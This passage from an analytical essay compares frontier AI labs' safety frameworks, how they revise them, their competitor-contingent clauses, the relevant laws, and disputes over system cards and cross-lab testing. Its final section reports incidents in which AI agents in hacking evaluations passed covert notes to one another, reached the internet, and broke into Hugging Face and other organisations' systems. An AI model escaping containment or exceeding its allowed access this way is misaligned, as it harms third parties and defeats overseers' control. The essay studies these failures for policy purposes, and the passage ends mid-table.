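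These counts make the frameworks look more alike than they are. Among the eight companies that METR lists as having conditions for halting development, Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it couldn't sufficiently mitigate. OpenAI promised to halt work on a model in its highest risk tier until it had specified adequate safeguards. NVIDIA mentioned only "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Google DeepMind gave examples of when further development would be acceptable, without promising to stop in other cases. An executive who saw only the count could easily conclude that all eight companies had promised to stop.

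Labs also use the word "threshold" to mean different things. Most labs set thresholds for what a model can do, but xAI's August 2025 framework set one for how often a model gives dangerous answers. xAI said it would deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A model with expert knowledge of weapons would meet that threshold if it reliably refused to share that knowledge.

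Even labs that do set a capability threshold for biological weapons draw it in different places. In paraphrase, three of them set the point at which a model needs stronger safeguards as follows:

| Lab and date of text | Who receives the help | What the help leads to | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | They make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and deploy it | None in the threshold itself |
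| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | They create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |

Suppose a model can guide a biology student through making a known pathogen, which tools from 2021 could not do, but cannot help the student release it. The model crosses OpenAI's threshold. It may not cross Anthropic's, which also requires help with releasing the pathogen, and whether it crosses Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm the company's staff expect. A second model that helps only trained virologists with little money could cross Google DeepMind's threshold, which concerns resources, but not Anthropic's or OpenAI's, which concern skill.

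So two labs can each report truthfully that a model is below the biological threshold and mean different things. The difference could grow over time because OpenAI's baseline stays fixed at 2021, while Amazon compares its models with whatever research and tools are publicly available. If those tools include other companies' models, a model could fall below Amazon's threshold simply because competitors had released similar ones.

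### How far each lab is from the best existing clauses

Stelling and colleagues tried to quantify what the frameworks commit each company to do by scoring all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. One criterion is whether the company states, at least in words, the maximum risk it will accept in each area.

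A company scores 0% for never mentioning a criterion, 25% for addressing it partly, 50% for addressing it moderately, and 100% for meeting the highest standard. Saying that it "may" do something earns a lower score than saying that it "will". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency across companies.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, G42 at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. xAI scored 16%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the researchers compared a young industry with ones that have had decades to develop their methods.

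They also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best clause on each criterion from any of the frameworks. This combined score can be much higher than any one company's because the companies are strong in different areas. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for its policy, 10% for an advisory committee and 0% for a management risk committee. OpenAI scored 0%, 90% and 0% on the same criteria. If the three criteria had equal weight, Anthropic would average 28% and OpenAI 30%. A company with Anthropic's executive, OpenAI's advisory committee and G42's risk committee, which scored 90%, would average 85%.

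No single lab's written policies therefore contain all of the best existing practice. Anthropic scores 20 points below the composite, and the median company scores only a third as high as the composite. A lab that measures itself against its highest-scoring rival will underestimate how much more companies have already put in writing. Google DeepMind, for instance, is 14 points behind Anthropic but 34 behind the composite.

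The gap is widest in governance, where the composite scores 75% and the median is 20%. Companies could borrow board risk committees and internal audits from banks and nuclear operators, so most seem to have left known methods unused. In risk analysis, the composite scores only 39%, perhaps because nobody has worked out good methods yet. On some criteria, a lab would gain nothing by copying the others, because no company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and none described a proper process for finding kinds of risk it hadn't already thought of.

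The composite gives some evidence against the claim that stronger commitments are impractical, because at least one company has made each of them. But on 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest-scoring company is outside the five that Stelling and colleagues treat as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). A company whose models are far from dangerous gives up little by promising a strict response to danger. The scores also don't show whether a clause that works at one company would work at another.

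Rankings also depend on what assessors count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it considered evidence beyond the frameworks. A company also earns credit under the criteria for describing a process, even if the process is poor. For example, a lab could score well for having a threshold even if it set the threshold too high for its test results ever to reach.

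### What companies leave out when they revise

These assessments date quickly. Six of the twelve companies have issued new frameworks since METR's December 2025 comparison. For example, Naver has dropped its goal of testing models every quarter, and Anthropic no longer uses a fourfold rise in effective computing power as a trigger for a full assessment.

Revisions can also remove a limit that a lab has already passed. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 included specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues point out that in July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability, and in August it published a final version without those thresholds. They add that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or weakened its commitments.

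Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, studied how much of this change companies disclose, using twelve policy revisions by seven companies. Zhu counted as a commitment any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, however loosely, from "must" down to "may". For each revision, Zhu matched every commitment in the old version to its counterpart in the new one, then identified new commitments. This produced 710 commitment instances.

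A change counts as material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly the company is bound, what it will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Rewording that leaves the commitment's force unchanged does not count. Zhu then asked whether someone reading only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. A silent revision is a material change that this account does not identify.

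xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions. The other eight contained 392 material changes, which Zhu sorted as follows:

| What the company's account conveys | Changes | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36% | Meta listed its switch from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models |
| The subject of the change, but not its direction or substance | 134 | 34% | Microsoft mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" when it moved from six-monthly to yearly reviews of its framework |
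| Nothing that identifies the change | 118 | 30% | OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access, leaving a discretionary clause on outside evaluation |

On the strict reading, a change counts as silent unless the reader could learn its direction, so the rate is (134 + 118)/392, or 64%. On the lenient reading, only the 118 changes in the last row count, so the rate is 30%. The difference matters in Microsoft's example, where a rival who saw the changelog would know to look at the review schedule but could just as well guess that Microsoft had made reviews more frequent.

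Anthropic left material changes unmentioned even when it explained a revision at length. Its account of version 3.0 of its policy, published in February 2026, runs to about 14,000 words and explains why the company gave up its promise to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues cite it as proof that companies can revise more openly. But Zhu found that 58 of the revision's 86 material changes were silent on the strict reading, and 27 on the lenient one. For example, Anthropic never mentioned that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

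A redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, helps readers see what changed in a policy. Anthropic is the only company that publishes redlines, and it did not publish one for version 3.0. For a smaller Anthropic revision with five material changes, the redline marked all five, while the company's written summaries omitted two of them on the strict reading.

#### Which way the commitments moved

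Across all twelve revisions, companies materially changed 306 existing commitments. Of these, 230 (75%) were weakened, removed or moved to another document. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. Without those mixed cases, the share is 70%.

It also leaves out 173 commitments that companies added. If each addition counted as a strengthening, the weakened share would be 48%. The study is good evidence that companies mostly loosen promises they have made. It doesn't settle whether whole frameworks have become weaker, because losing one promise to pause could matter more than gaining several promises to publish reports.

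This loosening fits one of the two signs of drift that Barkett and colleagues proposed. Zhu did not examine the other sign, which is whether revisions followed competitors' moves.

Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). On the lenient reading, the rates were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. So companies referred to both kinds of change about equally often but described weakenings more vaguely. For instance, Google DeepMind removed the example "2x" from its threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu does not claim that companies meant to hide anything. The people who write changelogs may be more inclined to describe what they have added.

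#### How far to trust the figures

Claude models did the first pass and the repeat codings. Zhu wrote the rules, settled the disputes, and was the only person who checked the coding by hand. On a sample of fifty commitments, two other Claude models agreed closely with Zhu's codes on which changes were material. Agreement on whether the company had announced the changes was only 0.59 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Anthropic makes Claude, and Anthropic's revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes, so coding by people or by another company's models would be a valuable check.

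The strict rate changed less than the lenient one when Zhu re-examined the disputed codes. It fell from 67% to 64%, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. Both rates also depend on the unit of counting. If one counts sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the strict rate is 49%. Nobody has done the same analysis for companies in other regulated industries, so we cannot tell whether AI labs are unusually quiet about their revisions.

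#### What a rival would get wrong

On the strict reading, a rival lab that knew the old versions well and has since read only the announcements would not know that companies had weakened 130 commitments and strengthened 28. It would therefore tend to overestimate how far the promises it remembers still hold. In the notation for misperception, its *e* for those promises would usually be positive.

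The same lab would also not know about 94 new commitments, so its view of the frameworks as a whole could be too generous or too harsh. In an assurance game, overestimating rivals' commitments could help by encouraging the lab to cooperate, at least until it read the documents.

A rival can avoid these mistakes by comparing the texts, which are mostly public, and some labs' policy staff may do so. They would need to check which file they had, because companies replaced nine files without changing the version label. Most of the edits were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta narrowed its framework to exclude models that match but don't surpass the most capable ones. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance document, so readers can't check its published list of changes.

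A lab's commitments may also be spread over more than one document. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

### Practice and belief

A lab's practice can fall short of its written policy. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests.

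A lab's practice can also be ahead of its published policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting it after a model called Astra came close to a critical threshold for hacking ability, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In September the company published early guidelines for justifying the safety of a training run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes them as based on what OpenAI had learned so far, with a framework to codify the practices still in progress. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how OpenAI contains models during research and monitors those its own staff use. A competitor who knew only the 2025 framework would have had an outdated idea of OpenAI's practice, and might have underestimated it.

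The frameworks are even weaker evidence of what labs believe. If one lab adopts another's clause, somebody at the first lab has probably read the other's policy or talked to the same advisers. But the lab may have copied the clause because it thinks its rivals follow it, because regulators like to see it, or because it was easy to include. Its executives could doubt that any rival keeps the promise. Outsiders can't tell from the wording, except perhaps in the few clauses where a lab makes its duties depend on what its competitors do.

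## Policies and laws that make a lab judge its rivals

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, contains three competitor-contingent commitments. These promises apply only if Anthropic judges that its rivals meet a stated condition.

| Scenario | Evidence Anthropic needs | What Anthropic must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads: it has a highly capable model or is about to | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
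| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, as far as it can judge, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic about the same or less | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

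The two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. To apply this definition to a rival, Anthropic would need to know how much research the rival's unreleased models can do, and the rival has good reason to keep that secret.

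Anthropic does not define "clear" or "strong" evidence. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and will then have to use its best judgment. Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite that introduced these clauses, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it is very hard for Anthropic to know the state of its competitors' safeguards, or even what their internal models can do.

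Anthropic's duty to delay when it has a lead is harder to trigger than to end. It must delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, but it may stop once it no longer believes that its lead is significant. A mistaken belief that a rival was catching up would be enough to end the duty.

Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies if even one competitor has a highly capable model and weak safeguards, because Anthropic then has no lead and not all competitors with such models are careful.

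### Four careful rivals

Suppose four rivals have highly capable models and all four have strong safeguards. Suppose also that Anthropic has an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each one, independently of the others. The chance that it gets strong evidence about all four is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

The clause gives Anthropic a duty to match its rivals only if it recognises all of them as careful. If all four rivals are careful and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of recognising each, it would recognise 3.2 of them on average, but 59% of the time it would miss at least one and have no duty to match them. The chance of recognising every rival would be 64% with two rivals and 17% with eight. To have a 90% chance with four rivals, Anthropic would need a 97% chance of recognising each.

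The chances of recognising each rival might not be independent. If all four rivals used the same outside assessors and Anthropic trusted those assessors, it would tend to recognise either all four rivals or none, and the chance of recognising all four could be closer to 80%. Shared assessors could therefore help even if they made no single lab easier to judge.

The opposite mistake is rarer in this example. If one of the four rivals were careless and Anthropic had a 10% chance of mistaking that rival for careful, Anthropic would wrongly conclude about 5% of the time (0.8³ × 0.1) that all four were careful. It might then delay a release it had no duty to delay. If Anthropic fails to recognise that all four rivals are careful, it loses nothing commercially, but the public may get weaker safeguards.

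Even when Anthropic doesn't recognise the scenario, it must keep the promises that apply whatever its rivals do. It must maintain at least its current protections against chemical and biological misuse, publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and grade itself publicly against a list of safety goals. It must also try to match a better safeguard at any one rival, if the cost is comparable. This clause is easier to trigger because it needs evidence about only one rival, and in the example Anthropic has a 99.8% chance of getting strong evidence about at least one of the four rivals.

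But Anthropic would be free either to release a highly capable model without a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or to hold the model back. In April 2026 it added a statement that it may pause in cases the appendix does not cover, and it now says in the policy that it would "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic's changelog lists no other change to the appendix since February, though labs' changelogs sometimes omit changes. It also lists a revised definition of the research threshold, which affects when the two promises to delay can apply.

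Beliefs about rivals can also enter Anthropic's decisions through what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that a model adds relatively little risk to what other companies' models already pose. If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must report what it knows about how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors'. If the argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. Unless Anthropic redacted the comparison, it would be rare direct evidence of what a lab believes about its rivals, and those rivals could correct it.

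### Why Anthropic reversed its rule

Anthropic's earlier policies also had a clause about competitors, but it worked the other way round. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the broader second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

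Under that rule, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals were careless. Since February 2026 it has started with more modest promises, which it must strengthen if rivals are careful or far behind. The two rules differ most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, because the new one then leaves the modest promises in place instead of the strong safeguards.

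Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If one lab paused while others continued, the labs with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI development moves, and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

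In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. First, it had found its danger thresholds more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, a single company probably could not provide some of the protections that future models might need. The think tank RAND, for example, calls its highest level of security "currently not possible".

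In the threshold model, too, a lab that is careful alone does worse. But Anthropic makes the stronger claim that the world could be worse off if Anthropic alone were careful. That claim depends on whether Anthropic makes other labs safer by leading. This is hard to check, and the company has a commercial interest in believing that it does.

Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity, is more pessimistic about coordination. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. If he is right, better information would not produce a shared pause, because Anthropic's low opinion of those companies would be accurate. He chose not to name the companies, so outsiders can't check his claim.

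Karnofsky also wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would unilaterally pause or significantly slow development because of a policy like this. This is one of the few direct statements of what someone at a lab believes about its rivals. Six months later, Constantin reported, OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. It did so partly because of Astra's hacking ability, but it was also responding to its models' break-in at another company in July. Two weeks may also not count as significant, so the episode is only weak evidence against Karnofsky's belief.

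#### Objections and replies

Many people had taken the old policy as a firm promise to pause, and some lost trust in Anthropic when it dropped the promise. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression. He points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, which had always allowed for competitors that did not keep similar commitments.

Williams and Freund also worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that governments would not react the same way if Anthropic admitted high risk in a report. Karnofsky replies that in the current political climate a pause would make Anthropic look deluded and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff. He does think a pause could be right in some future circumstances, but has little confidence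 that anyone can specify them in advance.

Another objection is that other companies could follow Anthropic in weakening their promises without adopting its new reports. Karnofsky thinks little would be lost, because he expects that none of them would have paused anyway and that abandoning the promise at the last moment would have sent a worse signal. But in this reply he overlooks the possibility that some rivals kept burdensome practices because they expected Anthropic to pause. If they did, their false belief supported the standard, and Anthropic's candour could weaken the standard by correcting that belief.

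Williams and Freund also argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They think it could have made more promises that don't depend on what rivals do, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. Still, they came to view the rewrite more favourably, partly because the old clause would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. Karnofsky says the old policy had already created enormous pressure to find that models were below the thresholds, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

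He expects little from the competitor clauses, which he describes as an attempt to signal intentions rather than solve a coordination problem. He opposed a stricter version that would have required Anthropic to pause if it lacked evidence about its rivals, because that could have forced a costly pause that nobody thought wise. But he thinks the clauses could help prevent a race to the bottom if every lab shared strong evidence of its safeguards, publicly or privately.

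### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI kept the kind of rule that Anthropic has since abandoned. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

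OpenAI needs proof before it can relax its requirements, so uncertainty about rivals is a reason to keep the requirements in place. The public announcement would let the other developer object if OpenAI had misjudged that developer. However, OpenAI's leadership decides whether the proof is good enough.

A rule to stay ahead of a careless rival prevents a race to the bottom only if labs judge each other accurately. Suppose two labs both have safeguards worth 8 on a ten-point scale, and each underrates the other by 2. The first lab thinks its rival is at 6 and lowers its own safeguards to 7, believing it is still ahead. The second lab then rates the first at 5 and drops to 6. The first now rates the second at 4 and drops to 5. If they had judged each other correctly, neither would have had grounds to lower its safeguards. The duties to confirm and to share information could stop this decline,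 but only if the labs have good evidence about each other.

OpenAI also considers its rivals in ordinary decisions, where the framework does not require rigorous confirmation. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose and any public evidence of their safeguards. A rival that keeps good safeguards secret could therefore look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI's own model could then seem to add less risk, and OpenAI could judge that model's safeguards sufficient sooner.

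OpenAI's rewrite of the framework may change these provisions. But on 1 September 2026 the company was still applying the existing text, which it used in *Path to Astra* to classify Astra as its first model with critical hacking capability.

Google DeepMind was less specific in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It said that some measures lose much of their value to society unless widely adopted. Strong protection against the theft of one lab's model, for instance, does little good if thieves can steal an equally dangerous model from another lab. Google DeepMind therefore presented these measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption might depend on whether other organisations adopted them too. It did not say how many others must do so, or what evidence it would need. If it wrongly believed that others had not adopted the measures,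 it could decline to adopt them too without breaking any stated rule.

### Who decides under the law

When a lab applies its own policy, it also judges its rivals. Under the law, someone else can overrule that judgment, though how easily varies.

The European Union's Code of Practice requires signatories to have a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. Labs can't meet this standard just by copying the best of what their rivals do, even if they know exactly what every rival does. The Code's safety chapter defines best practice as the methods that providers of the riskiest models accept as the best available. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice.

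The lab makes the first judgment, but the European Commission's AI Office can disagree. The Code is voluntary, and companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. If a lab misreads the standard and breaches the Act as a result, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Code exempts a model from outside evaluation if it is comparable to a safe model, provided the lab knows enough about the safe model's design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code presumes that a lab knows enough about its own models. For a rival's closed model, the lab would need information that competitors seldom share, and believing that the model is safe isn't enough. A lab that knows too little about its rivals therefore keeps the stricter duty, whereas under Anthropic's appendix a lack of evidence leaves the lab with the weaker one.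 A lab that wrongly treats its model as comparable skips testing that the Code requires.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, leaves more to companies. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", a phrase it does not define. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing the law, explains that it relies on companies to design suitable practices and disclose the evidence for them, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that much of the law codifies what major companies already said they did. The standard is therefore partly circular, because each lab looks to a consensus made up largely of its rivals' claims.

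A lab that honestly misjudges the consensus probably faces little penalty. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, such as a lab failing to follow its own framework or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. But the ban on false statements exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Overestimating the consensus could burden a lab more than underestimating it. If a lab writes an unusually strict practice into its framework because it thinks other labs all follow it, the law obliges the lab to comply. The lab can change the framework, but must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

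#### Negligence and the custom of a trade

Someone harmed by an AI system may also be able to sue the lab for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. A trade's usual practice, or custom, is evidence of what reasonable care requires, but it does not settle the question. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper*, decided by a federal appeals court in 1932. Two tugs had each lost a coal barge in a storm off New Jersey in 1928. They had no working radios, so they missed weather reports that would have led them to take shelter.

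The trial judge had found that nearly all such tugs carried radios. On appeal, Judge Learned Hand found that only one company supplied them, but still held the tugs liable. Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must decide in the end what care requires. A suitable radio was cheap and would have prevented the loss. The case also shows how hard it can be to establish an industry's practice, since two courts drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

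If a lab skips a precaution because it mistakenly thinks its rivals skip it too, a plaintiff can use the departure from custom as evidence of carelessness. Better information about rivals protects the lab from this mistake, but it doesn't protect a lab that correctly believes no rival takes the precaution. That lab can still lose the case if the precaution was a small burden compared with the harm it would have prevented.

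California's lawsuit against OpenAI could test how courts apply such reasoning to AI. The state sued in November 2026, alleging that the July break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A court needs a standard to judge whether safeguards are inadequate. If the question is whether OpenAI took reasonable care, the company could try to show that it contained its models as well as other labs did, but under *The T.J. Hooper* this would not be a complete defence. OpenAI wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its investigations of the break-in and other misaligned activity showed why stronger standards "are needed across the industry". OpenAI could cite this statement as a sign that its practice was ordinary, while California could cite it as an admission that ordinary practice was too weak.

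## Cases: what labs have said and done about one another's practice

A court could compare OpenAI's containment with that of other labs only if it knew what the others did, and labs seldom discuss their containment in public. They sometimes reveal what they think of one another when they criticise a rival, test its models or react to its accidents. These occasions give a biased sample of their beliefs, because public disputes tend to concern the most visible parts of safety practice. Rivals are more likely to criticise a lab for a missing document, which anyone can notice, than for cutting a test from three weeks to one, which no rival can see.

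### System cards

The custom of publishing a system card with each major model is one of those visible parts. According to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, several leading companies promised the White House in July 2023 to report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. xAI did not publicly join that promise, but it signed the Seoul commitments, which include disclosing what models can do and being open about risk assessments.

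Most leading labs publish a model card for their most capable models, but some cards have been late or missing. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published a safety report, and explained that the release was experimental. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card because it did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model.

Each company argued that the custom of publishing cards did not cover its release, and neither said that cards were unnecessary. This suggests that both expected criticism for breaking the custom. Such excuses are some evidence that a norm exists, but they also weaken it, because each lab decides for itself which of its models are experimental or at the frontier.

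In the spring of 2025, a lab would have been too optimistic to believe that its rivals published a card with every major release. OpenAI and Google eventually documented their most capable models, but a lab would have been wrong to expect even that of xAI, which had published no safety tests for earlier versions of Grok.

### Grok 4

When xAI released Grok 4 without a card in July 2025, safety researchers at two rival labs objected on X. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the omission "reckless" and a break from "industry best practices followed by other major AI labs". Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. Futurism reported that he named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek as labs that usually publish cards.

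xAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether a card existed. But Dan Hendrycks, a director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing. He said it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, though he gave no results.

His reply refutes the critics only if they had said that xAI ran no tests. Marks came close to saying this when he wrote that other labs at least did something to assess safety before release and document their findings, and that xAI did not. His statement is literally true if xAI tested the model but published nothing, though many readers would take it to mean that xAI ran no tests. Marks also wondered which evaluations xAI had run and whether it had run them properly, so he seems to have assumed that it ran some.

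Later evidence about the testing is mixed. In August xAI published a model card with results on biological, chemical and hacking capabilities, and it later reported outside testing in its survey answers to the Future of Life Institute. Both accounts come from xAI, and the card appeared about six weeks after the release, so it doesn't prove that the company finished its tests beforehand. Former employees gave the news site The Verge a bleaker account, which The Decoder summarised. One, who was not named, said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", a sweeping judgment that does not address the tests Hendrycks described.

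The critics were therefore right about publication, because xAI had broken a custom that their own employers mostly kept, and arguably its promise in Seoul. Anyone who concluded from the missing card that xAI had run no tests was probably wrong, but nobody outside the company can say how good the tests were.

Barak may have overestimated DeepSeek, which is on his list, if he thought it documented its safety tests much as Anthropic does. DeepSeek published a paper on its R1 model in January 2025 but added a safety evaluation only in the revised version that the journal *Nature* published that September.

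The dispute is unusually direct evidence of an expected standard, since people at two other labs criticised xAI for falling short of it. But the critics were two researchers posting under their own names, and their employers compete with xAI. Barak acknowledged the conflict of interest and said his criticism was not about competition. Marks conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own releases.

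xAI has since published cards for later models, including Grok 4.1. The criticism may have contributed, but at the end of July 2025 xAI also signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to report to the AI Office on their models' risks. Pressure from regulators could explain the new cards just as well.

### Testing each other's models

A lab can learn about a rival's models without relying on the rival's cards. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results in August. Each lab turned off some of the external safeguards on its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

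Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved at least as well overall as its own models. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to give simulated users detailed help with harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack. Anthropic could not have learned this about GPT-4.1 from a system card, because OpenAI had not published one.

OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On factual questions meant to provoke invented answers, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often but made up more answers.

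System cards seldom allow comparisons between labs' models because each lab tests its models with its own questions. If one card reports a 5% failure rate and another 10%, the first lab may have a safer model or may just have asked easier questions. Running the same tests on both labs' models removes that ambiguity, but the comparison is still not entirely fair, because a lab usually develops its tests on its own models. OpenAI warned that differences in access and the labs' familiarity with their own systems made exact comparisons difficult.

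Neither lab published a prediction beforehand, so the results can't show whether either had misjudged the other. They also describe how models behave, which is only indirect evidence of how a lab works. Anthropic learned how GPT-4.1 responds to a would-be terrorist, but not how long OpenAI had tested the model or who had approved its release. Both labs volunteered, and a lab that expected embarrassing results could have declined.

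### The break-in at Hugging Face

A lab that tests a rival's model also learns little about how the rival contains its models during its own tests. In July 2026 it emerged that some labs were mistaken even about their own containment.

Labs measure a model's hacking ability in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and often switch off some of the usual safeguards to see what the model can do. In one such test, ExploitGym, models try to turn 898 real software flaws into working attacks. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped the test's academic creators run it on the companies' models. Using the same test did not mean that the labs contained it in the same way.

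OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's containment failed. The sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. During training in May, AI agents began leaving notes for one another in this service, then found a way to make it send internet requests for them. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. The leaders handling an outage of the service in early July did not know about the notes, so they had the service rebuilt and let the hacking tests resume.

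By 8 July the agents had new ways to communicate and to reach the internet. Many were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and some looked for answers elsewhere, using exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws to break into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Researchers from two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

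OpenAI already had protections that would probably have helped, but it had not applied them to these tests. In later trials, the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT made the models up to 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and it estimates that its current ones would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The company monitored many of its main training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents. A rival that knew this could reasonably, but wrongly, have assumed that OpenAI also monitored its most dangerous tests.

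#### What other labs found when they looked

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later and said so publicly on 21 July. In response, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet.

It found six such runs in which Claude had then entered real organisations' systems, or about one in 23,500. The earliest was in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environments, had known that the internet was accessible. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

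A week later Meta disclosed a similar incident, also in a test run with Irregular.

| Lab | How its models reached the internet | Whose systems they entered | Lab's disclosure |
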